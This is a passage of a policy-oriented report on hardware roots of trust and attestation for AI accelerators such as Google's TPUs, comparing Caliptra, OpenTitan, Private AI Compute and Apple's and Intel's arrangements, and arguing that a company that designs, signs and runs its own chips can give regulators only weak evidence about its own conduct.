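CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* assigns identity, secure boot, measured boot and attestation to the shared core, and fault recovery and chip-specific start-up steps to a second part. Chip makers build the second part's firmware from a reference kit, so two chips that both contain Caliptra can run different code there.

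### Separate signatures for the vendor and the owner

Caliptra distinguishes between the vendor, which makes the chip, and the owner, which runs it. The vendor writes and signs the firmware, and the owner can separately authorize it with its own key.

If Microsoft bought processors with Caliptra from AMD and required both companies to sign the firmware, neither could put new firmware on Microsoft's machines without the other's approval, and an attacker would need both companies' keys to do so.

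This protection is weaker when a company makes the chip for itself. If Maia contained Caliptra, Microsoft would be both vendor and owner. Requiring two signatures would still help if one key were stolen, but both signatures would come from Microsoft unless an outsider held one of the keys.

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) lists a feature for transferring ownership, which lets a new owner endorse the code that the chip runs. A buyer of TPUs would need this sort of mechanism to refuse a firmware update from Google.

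### Which chips contain Caliptra?

Companies have made many plans to use Caliptra, but few have named a product that does. In 2022, Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presented it as a block for processors, GPUs and accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024. Bryankel, writing for Microsoft in October 2025, claimed "broad adoption" but gave no examples.

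*Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of notes by ksayid on a personal website, gives a more cautious account, stating that the first chips with Caliptra were only beginning to appear in 2026. The chip company Axiado advertises a product that includes Caliptra, but it is a server control chip, not an accelerator.

Some evidence suggests that TPUs use Caliptra. Google has linked Caliptra to TPUs in general, and in its slides it calls Ironwood's built-in root of trust an "integrated root-of-trust (iROT)". NCC Group (2023) uses almost the same abbreviation for Caliptra, but the term can describe any root of trust inside a chip, so Ironwood may contain either Caliptra or a design of Google's own.

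None of these statements ties Caliptra to a particular accelerator on the market. A buyer who cares about this should ask for the chip's name, its Caliptra version and the certificate it presents.

The founders also keep control of the project. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), anyone can integrate Caliptra and join the discussions, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which design accelerators for their own clouds in China, could therefore use the public design, but they would need American companies' agreement to sell the result under the Caliptra name.

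### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is also an open design. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the Titan chips in Google's servers. Its Earl Grey version is a separate chip with its own secure boot.

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* divides control between the device's owner and the "Silicon Creator", the party that set up the chip when it was made. The device runs only code signed by one of the two. Only the Silicon Creator can sign certain early boot stages, so the owner can't replace them. Someone who buys the device used has to trust the Silicon Creator but not the previous owner, who couldn't have altered those stages.

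OpenTitan also has a version that can be built into a larger chip, which makes it a possible alternative to Caliptra. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes this version's unusual ability to store patches to its read-only code in fuses, which are tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently. The patches help fix mistakes in a chip's first code, but they also mean that someone who has read the published start-up code may not know exactly what a particular chip runs first.

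These documents explain how OpenTitan works, but they don't show that it protects any particular cloud's servers or that any company has put the built-in version into an accelerator.

### What outsiders learn from a published design

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. Caliptra's developers publish their test programs and results along with the design, and independent companies have used formal methods to check parts of it. Researchers can repeat that work, whereas readers of NCC Group's report on Amazon's Nitro have to rely on what Amazon's engineers told NCC Group.

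NCC Group also assessed Caliptra, for Microsoft, under OCP SAFE, a program that Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up in 2023 so that approved outside companies could review hardware and firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) notes that the assessment covered version 0.9. Caliptra has since gained new cryptography and many more functions, so the assessment doesn't show that version 2.1 is secure.

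Anyone who reads the design still has to trust that the finished chip matches it. The company that builds Caliptra into a chip can customize it, and a mistake or deliberate change could enter before or during manufacturing. The chip's attestation can't rule this out, for the same reason that it can't reveal false read-only code.

Firmware is easier to check than circuits. If a company publishes its source code and a repeatable way to compile it, an outsider can compile the code, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the attestation. A match connects the public code to the running firmware, if the hardware reports the hash accurately. But the source code alone doesn't show what other versions the company has signed. The company could sign the published version and also sign a different one for selected machines, and both signatures would be valid.

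An open root of trust also leaves most of the chip closed. According to Bryankel, the complete Caliptra subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key handling. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting memory. Maia 200 has 140 billion transistors, so Caliptra's logic would make up about 0.005 percent of a chip that size. Publishing that logic would reveal nothing about the circuits that handle the model and the user's data.

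### The four companies compared

The table lists server and accelerator protection separately where the companies' publications allow it. Meta's column is based only on ServeTheHome's account of Meta's 2026 talk. Amazon's last entry is based on ABI Research, which describes the Nitro System as proprietary but notes that parts of the Nitro Enclaves software are open source.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
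|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust named | Titan in servers; an unnamed one inside Ironwood | Nitro Controller in servers; none named in Trainium | Cerberus in servers; none named in Maia | Not mentioned |
| Accelerator firmware covered | Ironwood has hardware support for secure boot; details unpublished | Possibly, by the Nitro Controller | Possibly, by Cerberus | Not mentioned |
| Customer-visible attestation | For confidential virtual machines; not documented for TPUs by mid-November 2026 | For the customer's software on Trainium2, but not the chip's firmware | For confidential machines on other companies' chips; not described for Maia | Not mentioned |
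| Outside review | Early version of Caliptra, which Google helped found | Nitro's design, in 2023 | Early version of Caliptra; Azure Integrated HSM | Not mentioned |
| Open design | Caliptra, though its use in specific TPUs is unconfirmed | No, apart from some Nitro Enclaves software | Caliptra, though its use in Maia is unconfirmed; firmware of the Integrated HSM | Not mentioned |

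## What can an outsider verify about a service that runs on TPUs?

An outsider can verify very little directly. The best-documented example is Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025 to process phone users' data with its Gemini models on TPUs. The phone checks that the server it contacts can use a particular key, and Google's systems check everything else. Google has also hired outside reviewers and publishes hashes of the service's software. In two other arrangements on Google's servers, Apple and Intel do some of the checking, but neither involves TPUs.

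### The path of a request

A phone sends a task to Private AI Compute when the task needs a larger model than the phone can run. Pixel phones use it to summarize voice recordings in more languages, 9to5Google reports. Other requests may contain the user's private messages or whatever is on the screen. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that nobody else, "including Google", has access to these data.

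*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the route that a request takes. It summarizes a review done for Google by NCC Group, the security company that had earlier assessed Amazon's Nitro.

1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet infrastructure companies. The relay hides the phone's network address from Google.
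2. A frontend server at Google receives the request.
3. An orchestration server chooses a TPU machine.
4. The TPU machine runs the model.
5. The answer goes back to the orchestration server and through a safety filter, which checks it against Google's policies, and then returns to the phone.

Google runs everything after the relay. The frontend, the orchestration server and the filter run in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on ordinary processors with AMD's security technology. For the TPU machines, Google uses what it calls a hardened TPU platform, with protection "comparable to a typical TEE". According to Google, nobody can open a command line on these machines.

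### Who checks each link

The phone's software contains the frontend's public key, so the phone can encrypt a request that only the matching private key can decrypt. The private key is in Keystore, a Google service that stores keys and uses them for other programs, so the frontend can't decrypt the request itself. Keystore decrypts a request only if the frontend presents a token from Borg Prime, the central system that assigns tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the frontend's attestation.

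The servers behind the frontend identify themselves in a similar way. Each server that runs in a trusted execution environment generates a key pair when it starts. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation and signs a token for the public key.

| Link | What has to be true | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and frontend | The frontend can use the private key that matches the phone's built-in public key | The phone |
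| Frontend and Keystore | The frontend has a valid token from Borg Prime | Google (Keystore) |
| Frontend and Borg Prime | The frontend runs the right software in a genuine trusted execution environment | Google (Borg Prime) |
| Frontend and orchestration server | Each has a token from Borg Prime for its key | Google (the two servers) |
| Orchestration server and TPU machine | The TPU machine's attestation matches Google's internal reference values | Google (its internal attestation system) |

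The phone checks only the first link. Its only assurance about the TPU comes from trusting the frontend, which trusts the orchestration server, which trusts the TPU machine. Google calls this "transitive trust". It is a form of the implicit attestation described in the first section, because the phone treats the server's ability to use a key as proof that Google approved the server's software.

Google also describes the connection as mutual attestation, but the phone gets only the outcome of Google's check on the server. The frontend, by contrast, examines evidence about the phone's condition and the app that sent the request, using a certificate chain that starts with the phone's manufacturer.

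Google's internal attestation starts from Titan and covers the TPU machine's host computer, from the first changeable code up to the operating system. Google hasn't specified whether the evidence also covers the TPU's own firmware.

If a rogue administrator adds a few lines to the frontend that copy every request to another computer, the altered program has a different hash, so Borg Prime does not issue it a token. Without a token, Keystore does not decrypt anything, and the phone's request stays unreadable. The trusted execution environment also keeps the administrator from reading the frontend's memory.

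### What NCC Group reviewed

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, starting in April 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, 64 on detailed reviews of selected parts and 15 on the public report, which NCC Group released on November 11. They read all of the frontend's source code, so this review was deeper than the one of Nitro.

The detailed reviews covered the frontend, the encrypted connections, the relay, the log of released software, the handling of crashes and the limits on outgoing traffic. The scope excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates the frontend from its host, and the phone apps, which decide what to send. The TPU platform was part of the architecture review, but none of the detailed reviews covered the chip's firmware or how the chip starts.

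Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, none rated high or critical. They rate three as medium, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings are flaws that would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory by sending it too much data, which threatens the service's availability but not its users' privacy. Google replied that it was working on both flaws.

The third medium finding does concern privacy. A phone has to identify itself as a genuine device before it can send an anonymous request. If only one person were using the service at the time, Google could match the two steps by their timing and identify the sender. Someone who regularly sends unusually large documents would also be easier to recognize. Google answered that such matching is difficult because so many people use the service at once, and NCC Group understood that a further fix was in development.

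For some checks, the consultants had to rely on what Google showed them. When a program crashes, engineers often save a copy of its memory, which in this case could contain a user's messages. Google has switched this off, but the consultants lacked permission to check this themselves. Instead, Google shared a screen and deliberately crashed the three programs it says handle raw user data, and no copy appeared. The consultants could not rule out that other programs also handle such data.

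They saw that developers could still read error messages from the crashed programs. Google replied that it automatically strips user data from these messages, although it could not rule out mistakes.

The consultants also looked briefly at more than 370 connections that the service's programs are allowed to open to other Google services, and found few that obviously affected privacy. These limits on connections mainly prevent accidents, because a malicious program could ignore them.

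### Why users still have to trust Google

Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected against malicious insiders. Google, "as a whole organization", could still decide to expose the data to outsiders. In the example, Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to the altered frontend anyway. Keystore would accept the token, and the phone would detect no difference.

The reviewers consider this power unavoidable. A chip has to see the data it computes with, so whoever designs and builds the chip could add a hidden way to get them out. Two techniques could prevent this in theory. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Multi-party computation splits a task among several companies so that they can read the data only if enough of them work together. Both can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature,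 but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. For now, practical AI services compute with unencrypted data, so users have to trust the hardware's maker.

This is a good argument about the TPU, but it doesn't show that the TPU's maker must also run Borg Prime and Keystore. Google would have to design a hidden channel into a chip before manufacturing it, and the channel would then sit in thousands of chips where someone might find it. By contrast, issuing a false token requires no new hardware, and Google could stop the next day. An outside company could take over or monitor the issuing of tokens while Google still makes the TPUs. Anderson and colleagues knew of no further "commercially reasonable mitigations", but seven months later Apple announced an arrangement that takes several of these decisions away from Google.

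The relay is the one part of Private AI Compute that limits Google as a whole. It depends on a blind signature, which lets Google approve a phone's token without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone chooses a token t and a random number r. Google's public key contains a number e, and its private key contains a number d. The phone sends Google t × rᵉ, which looks random. Google checks that the phone is genuine and signs:

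(t × rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ × r

The two keys are related so that raising r to the power e and then d gives r again (all results are remainders after division by a large number in the public key). The phone divides by r and keeps tᵈ, a valid signature on t. When the phone later presents t with this signature, Google can tell that it approved the token, but not for which phone.

Google could therefore read requests through an altered frontend but still have trouble picking out one person's requests. The protection fails if a request contains the person's name, or if the relay company helps Google. Helping would break the relay company's contract with Google, and the reviewers think it would most likely result from legal pressure such as a court order.

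### What the published hashes show

Before the application programs on Private AI Compute's servers handle any traffic, Google publishes their hashes in an online ledger. A reader who sees a new hash can tell that Google has changed a program, but not whether the change corrected a spelling mistake or added a way to copy messages.

The ledger is more useful to someone who has the program. An auditor can hash the copy that Google provides and confirm that the hash is in the ledger, so Google can't show the auditor a harmless version it never registered. The auditor still has to study the program to judge what it does, which is much easier with the source code.

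Phone users can't connect the ledger to the server that handles their requests, because the server doesn't send them its hashes. In November 2025, connecting the two required access to Google's internal systems. As Anderson and colleagues put it, "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could verify whether anyone had compromised the service's components.

The instructions for those auditors also didn't explain how to recognize a genuine signing key, so the procedure would have succeeded with an attacker's key. One of the tools repeated whatever text it received, which an attacker could have used to display a false confirmation. Google says it has fixed the tool. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the log included all the configuration files that affect security.

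The ledger probably covers the program that runs models on the TPU machines, since an example in the review uses a signing key with "model_server_tpu" in its name. Google describes the ledger's entries as application programs, which would not normally include TPU firmware.

Pixel owners can also turn on a log that shows when their phone contacted Private AI Compute. The log confirms that the phone sent something, but doesn't show what happened to it afterward.

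### What Google had delivered by late 2026

In its November 2025 brief, Google promised to let experts inspect attestation evidence from phones and servers. It also planned further audits, more access to code and programs, and rewards for people who find security holes in the service.

Inspecting the evidence is the most important of these steps because it would connect the ledger to running machines. An expert could compare the hashes in a server's evidence with the published ones and spot an unregistered frontend. Anderson and colleagues expect this would probably make even cooperation under a court order detectable. How much the comparison proves would depend on who vouches for the evidence. AMD can vouch for the frontend's processor, but the TPU machine's evidence starts from Titan, so an expert would again rely on Google.

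Google DeepMind published an update, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), on September 23. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has also released an updated technical brief, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. It therefore appears to have kept its promise of further audits.

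Inspection of the evidence seems not to have been available yet. Help Net Security reports that devices "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, but gives no date. Having the phone itself check the server's evidence would go further than the original promise, which was about experts. It would be a large improvement for the frontend, but would help with the TPU only if the phone also received evidence from the TPU machine.

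The update is mainly about a planned memory for Private AI Compute, which until now has erased everything at the end of each task. Google wants to store information about each user in encrypted form, with the keys only on the user's devices. If the design works as described, Google could not read the stored data without the user's devices, even under a court order. But a server has to decrypt the memory temporarily whenever a model uses it, and the user then depends on the same chain of checks as before.

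### Apple's service on Google's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device. It had run only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers, but on June 8, 2026, Apple announced that Google's cloud would run some of the work, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Google's machines for this work have Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chip.

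According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still approves the service's software, and its devices trust no other software. Apple records all the Google hardware in the service in a ledger that works like a transparency log. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also promises to publish all the programs and to give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode.

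These rules would make the altered frontend much harder to hide. If Google changed the software on these servers, Apple's devices would reject the new version unless Apple had approved it. To disguise the change, Google would need false reports from at least two roots of trust, and it makes only one of them. Even Google as a whole could not do this alone unless it found a security hole in the other company's hardware.

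Users have to trust Apple instead, since Apple could approve harmful software itself. But if Apple publishes every program as promised, researchers would be able to see any harmful software it approved.

This design was still incomplete in June 2026. Apple planned to add the protections gradually over the summer and publish a fuller technical account later in the year. Other customers may not get the same terms. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the work will benefit all Google Cloud users, but they don't mention whether another customer could keep its own ledger of Google's hardware.

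Apple's announcement doesn't explain why the service uses Nvidia GPUs rather than TPUs. One possible reason is the rule about independent vendors. Google makes both Titan and the TPU, so a second company would have to vouch for the TPU's firmware, and no company is known to do that.

### Intel as the verifier

Google's Confidential Space lets organizations combine data without showing them to one another or to Google. Two hospitals could use it to train a model on both sets of patient records. By default, Google is the verifier. Google Cloud collects endorsements from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, then compares the evidence with reference values and rules that it maintains itself.

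Since June 2026, customers have been able to choose Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, instead. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, present it as independent verification. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, tested the combination for NCC Group before its general release and described how it works. In the hospitals' case, the steps would be:

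1. Google's server starts the hospitals' program in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor. Intel's security technology records measurements of the machine and signs them.
2. The machine sends the signed measurements to Intel Trust Authority.
3. Intel checks the signature and certificates and makes sure that nobody has revoked the key.
4. Intel fetches the reference values and rules from Google, checks Google's signature on them and compares them with the measurements.
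5. If everything matches, Intel issues a signed token.
6. The cloud service that stores the patient records, which was AWS in the test, checks the token and the hash of the hospitals' program. It then gives the program access to the records.

Step 4 limits Intel's independence because Google supplies the list that Intel compares against. Pey and colleagues point out that an attacker who took over Intel's service would still need an accomplice inside Google. They also describe an attack from Google's side, in which someone changes the reference values so that Intel accepts altered firmware. They recommend requiring several people to approve each change. That would stop a single employee but not Google as a company, because Google signs the values.

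For this reason, their summary that the arrangement "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google" is too strong. Google can no longer declare that a machine passed when its measurements don't match the list. It can still change the list, but it would have to send Intel a signed copy. If Intel kept that copy, it would be evidence outside Google's control.

### Which checks leave Google's hands

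| Task | Private AI Compute | Apple's service on Google Cloud | Confidential Space with Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for the main processor | AMD | Intel | Intel |
| Vouching for the accelerator | Google | Nvidia | Nvidia, if the customer uses its GPUs |
| Approving the software | Google | Apple | Google for the underlying system, the customer for its own program |
| Checking the evidence | Google | Apple's devices | Intel |
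| Releasing the data or key | The phone, then Google's Keystore | Apple's devices | A service the customer chooses |
| Recording which machines belong to the service | Google | Apple | Google |
| Running the data center | Google | Google | Google |

All three arrangements rely on hardware to protect its own signing keys. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted execution environments, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) calls these attacks "real and documented".

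Google could hand some of its tasks in Private AI Compute to others without changing the TPU. Another company could approve the software or check the evidence, and phones could check AMD's certificate for the frontend themselves. At launch, however, Google promoted the service's use of "one seamless Google stack" as a strength.

It would be harder to have someone other than Google vouch for the accelerator. AMD's technology already protects the frontends of Private AI Compute, but that hasn't given users any independent evidence about the TPU. The confidential TPU 8tx has an AMD host processor, so TechRadar argues that AMD will have a crucial part in protecting TPUs outside Google's buildings. Users of a TPU 8tx would still lack independent evidence about the accelerator if Google alone vouched for it.

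## What changes when one company designs the chip, signs its firmware and runs the cloud?

When one company designs an accelerator, signs its firmware and runs the data center, its attestations are still good evidence that no rogue employee or intruder has altered a machine. But they are weak evidence about the company's own decisions, because it controls almost everything an outsider would use to check them.

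### The argument step by step

The argument below uses Google as the example, but most of it also applies to Amazon.

1. An attestation is only as reliable as the endorsement of the device's signing key and the reference values with which the verifier compares it.
2. For the TPUs in its own cloud, Google supplies both. It also verifies the result and operates the machine.
3. A regulator's question is often about Google's own conduct, such as whether it is running software it promised not to run.
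4. On that question, therefore, a successful attestation adds little to Google's word.

The first premise follows from how attestation works. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation fails if an attacker can change the endorsements or reference values, or can get the manufacturer to endorse a key the attacker controls.

If Google wanted to deceive a regulator, it could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as a TPU's. When the regulator sent a random number, the laptop would sign it together with the approved hashes. The response would pass all the regulator's checks, although no TPU took part. The certificate check normally catches a fake key, but it can't when the manufacturer issues the false certificate.

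Google could also install altered firmware on a real TPU and add the firmware's hash to the approved list. The attestation would still be true, but "approved" firmware would now include the altered version.

It is well documented that Google endorses each Titan chip and maintains the approved values for its servers. Google has not published who endorses the keys in its TPUs, but no other company is known to do it. Birkholz and colleagues tell designers who combine roles to check that the system is still secure "despite the lack of separation". They also say that a device's owner or user must often be unable to extract or change its keys, because that person could otherwise forge evidence. For example, a mobile phone user normally has no influence over how the manufacturer protects the keys. By contrast, Google both designed and owns the TPUs in its cloud.

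The third premise holds only for some questions. A regulator might want to know whether a thief could copy a model's weights. Google has its own reasons to prevent that, and its attestation system helps. The opponents in Google's published threat model are rogue employees and outside attackers. The argument applies when the company might gain from a false answer, for example if it had exceeded a legal limit on the size of a training run.

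The conclusion is that an attestation adds little, not that it adds nothing. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much depends on who installed the software:

P(forbidden | pass) = P(pass | forbidden) × P(forbidden) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose the regulator initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a machine runs forbidden software, and that machines without such software pass attestation 99 percent of the time. (All the starting numbers are invented.) If an intruder installed the software without Google's knowledge, perhaps 1 percent of the affected machines would pass, so a pass would lower the probability to about 0.1 percent. If Google installed the software itself and prepared the attestation to match, perhaps 95 percent would pass, so a pass would lower the probability only to 9.6 percent.

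### Who fills the five roles

The table compares three uses of an accelerator. The TPU columns are based on the assumption that Google attests its TPUs the same way as its other hardware, which it has not confirmed in detail.

| | Nvidia GPU rented from Google's cloud | TPU rented by an outside customer | TPU that Google uses for its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU and the protected virtual machine that controls it | The TPU and its server | The TPU and its server |
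| Endorser | Nvidia for the GPU; AMD or Intel for the processor | Google | Google |
| Reference-value provider | Nvidia for the GPU; Google for the virtual machine's firmware; the customer for its own software | Google | Google |
| Verifier | Nvidia, or the customer | Google | Google |
| Relying party | The customer | Google, which then gives the customer a machine that passed | Google |
| What a false report about the accelerator needs | Google and Nvidia acting together | Google deceiving its customer | Google alone |

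The cloud company doesn't control the important steps in checking a GPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service explains that NVIDIA generates the values when it builds the GPU's driver and firmware, then signs and hosts them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes another service, which compares a GPU's evidence with those values and returns a signed result. Customers can also run the check themselves. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives instructions for compiling a tool that picks a random number, collects the GPU's evidence and verifies it inside the customer's own virtual machine.

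If Google altered the firmware of a rented Nvidia GPU, it could not sign a false report, because it doesn't have the GPU's private key. It also could not add the altered version to Nvidia's list. To hide the change, Google would need Nvidia's help, a security flaw, or a physical attack that extracted the key. Nvidia could hide a back door in its own firmware without anyone's help, but it doesn't run Google's data centers.

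Customers who rent TPUs have no such second company to rely on. Even with the planned TPU 8tx, AMD's only role may be to endorse the host processor. Customers still have some protection, because they run their own programs on the chip and may notice strange behavior. They can also negotiate for information in their contracts. But firmware that secretly copied data might leave no sign that their programs could detect.

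When Google uses TPUs for its own models, it doesn't need to provide attestations to anyone outside the company. A regulator that asked for them would become a relying party, but the evidence, endorsements, reference values and probably the verification would still come from Google.

Amazon's customers have more control than Google's TPU customers because they can verify their own software on a Trainium2 server. But the evidence they rely on comes from Amazon's Nitro system, so Amazon could deceive a customer without another company's help. If Amazon trains its own model on Trainium, it can fill all five roles.

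The problem therefore depends on who uses the chip as well as who made it. If Meta trains a model on Nvidia GPUs in its own data center, Nvidia still endorses the hardware. But about three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, so Google can do most of its work on machines that no outside company endorses.

### Approved code, declared machines and actual use

A regulator may want to know whether a machine runs approved code, whether the company has declared all its machines, or what the machines computed. Attestation is designed to check the code. It would help much less with the other two questions, even if an independent company endorsed every TPU.

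Suppose Google declares 100,000 TPUs at three sites, and a regulator receives a valid attestation from every one. If Google has another 20,000 TPUs at a fourth site, the regulator gets the same result. It sends random numbers only to the machines on its list, so an undeclared machine never has to attest. Hiding machines this way requires no forged certificate or altered firmware, so it is technically much easier than faking a report, although people could still notice the building or its electricity supply.

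Google can keep unapproved machines off its own network by denying them a credential. A regulator can't rely on this to exclude undeclared machines, because Google issues the credentials and could give them to the 20,000 TPUs at the fourth site.

An endorsement doesn't supply a complete list of machines either. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. The manufacturer can confirm that a laptop is genuine, but other people's laptops are genuine too, so the company needs its own list. A regulator worries instead that genuine machines are missing from the list, but it too needs information from a source other than the endorsement.

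Nvidia could provide some of that information, since it knows how many GPUs it has sold. According to its privacy notice, its attestation service also collects each GPU's unique identity and the internet address the request came from. If Nvidia still had these records and agreed to share them, they might reveal a GPU that attested from a site the operator had not declared, but they would not reveal one that never attested.

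Boot attestation doesn't show what an approved machine computed, so a regulator couldn't use it alone to enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model. Someone would also have to record which programs ran, for how long and on which data, and combine the records from thousands of chips. If Google wrote both the training program and the software that kept the records, the regulator would still depend on Google.

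### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is an example of a manufacturer that cheated on a test of its own product. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched on the full emission controls during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

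Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy more than a year earlier. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, they put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

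The laboratory tests missed the excess emissions because Volkswagen controlled how the car behaved and could make it behave differently during a test. The road tests found them because neither the instruments nor the driving conditions depended on Volkswagen. A cloud company could similarly keep one group of machines correctly configured for attestation and do other work on different machines.

A regulator who relies on an attestation is in a weaker position than the EPA was with Volkswagen. In the emissions tests, Volkswagen supplied only the car, and the laboratory measured the exhaust with its own instruments. In an attestation, the company's hardware also takes and signs the measurements.

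Independent measurement was also easier for cars. Anyone can buy a car, drive it on a public road and analyze its exhaust. Some customers can now buy TPUs, but examining their own chips doesn't show them what firmware runs in Google's data centers. The results of a computation can also stay inside the data center. Outsiders can measure electricity use and heat, but these are better indicators of how hard the machines worked than of what they computed.

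A cloud company can replace the firmware on its own machines within days or weeks, whereas Volkswagen could not remove the evidence from millions of cars that belonged to other people. But a regulator who had kept signed attestations would have an exact record of the company's earlier claims, which investigators could later compare with other evidence.

There is no public evidence that Google or Amazon has falsified an attestation. Volkswagen had a strong motive to cheat on emissions tests, because its engines could not meet the US limits at the cost and performance it wanted. A cloud company's motive to falsify an attestation would depend on how much a rule restricted its business.

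### Merchant chips also depend on their maker

One objection is that Nvidia asks for the same trust as Google does. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both the endorser and the reference-value provider for its networking products. Nvidia also fills both roles for its GPUs.

Adding another verifier doesn't remove this dependence. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together. The service checks the Intel processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, then includes Nvidia's signed answer in its own result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel does not issue a result. Intel also has a version that compares the GPU's evidence with reference values locally, but it still gets those values and the certificates' status from Nvidia.

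When a regulator investigates a cloud company that uses Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia vouches for machines that someone else runs. That is stronger evidence than the cloud company vouching for itself. However, nobody can attest an Nvidia GPU without trusting Nvidia, so a regulator investigating Nvidia's firmware would have the same difficulty as one investigating Google's.

Buying GPUs from Nvidia separates the chip's designer from the cloud's operator, but how much assurance this adds depends on how independent Nvidia is of the cloud company. The largest cloud companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers, so it has a commercial reason not to upset them. If Nvidia trains a model on GPUs in its own data center, it designs the chip, signs the firmware and runs the data center, as Google does with its TPUs.

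### Employees and customers as checks

Another objection is that Google can act only through its employees, and Google Cloud requires more than one person to approve administrative actions. Anderson and colleagues likewise concluded that no single insider could leak users' data from Private AI Compute, although Google as a whole could.

These controls make a secret fraud by a few employees difficult. They also make a fraud ordered by management more likely to leak. If n people each have an independent probability p of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is:

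1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 percent chance per person, this is about 14 percent for three people and 64 percent for twenty.

The formula assumes that the participants understand what they are doing. An engineer who approves a new firmware hash may see only a routine update, and a lawyer may tell the few people who know more that the project is legal and confidential. People in the same company also influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. US prosecutors later charged Volkswagen engineers, managers and the former chief executive. The company had sold the affected cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, and no employee had publicly exposed the software before the road tests did.

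Large customers are a better check because the cloud company doesn't control them. The terms Apple obtained for its work on Google's servers show that a customer with a large enough budget can get evidence that Google doesn't offer everyone.

But Apple checks only the machines that handle its users' requests, and those have Nvidia GPUs. No customer has a reason to check the TPUs on which Google trains its own models. A customer's interests may also differ from a regulator's. Anthropic wants to be sure Google can't read its model weights, but it might be happy for Google to underreport how much computing power Anthropic uses. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which gives them a further interest in its success.

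### Legal risk and accountability

A false attestation could also lead to fines or criminal charges, depending on which legal duties apply. Attestation strengthens this deterrent somewhat, because a company can dispute the meaning of a vague promise to use approved software more easily than it can explain away thousands of signed statements, each with a hash and a random number the regulator chose.

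The deterrent is weaker if nobody is likely to discover the lie. In simple terms:

expected penalty = probability of discovery × penalty

Legal risk deters cheating best when there is an independent way to detect it. A $4 billion fine has an expected cost of $2 billion if the chance of discovery is 50 percent, but only $40 million if the chance is 1 percent, which a large cloud company could easily afford. Volkswagen cheated for years despite the threat of punishment, and in January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. Legal risk also works poorly when the signed statement is literally true, as it would be if Google had added the altered firmware to its approved list.

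The remaining objection is that one accountable company may be easier to regulate than a long supply chain. An attestation from a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU can involve Google, Nvidia and either AMD or Intel, and when it fails, it may not be obvious who is responsible. For instance, Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation sometimes reports a mismatch in one measurement. Google and Nvidia are working on a fix, and in the meantime customers have to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. A regulator who saw this mismatch would have to ask both companies whether it mattered.

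With a TPU, the regulator could send most of its questions to Google. Google has the source code, signing records, approved hashes and maintenance logs, and would struggle to blame a supplier for firmware it signed itself. One order could require changes across the whole fleet. Google has outside suppliers for its TPUs, including Broadcom and TSMC, but they don't operate the machines in its cloud.

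This is a good reason to give regulators access to one company's records and staff, but it is a poor reason to rely on that company's attestations. If Google answered every question promptly and in detail, the regulator would know whom to hold responsible for a false answer but would still need another source to find out that it was false.

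## What can governments demand to see today?

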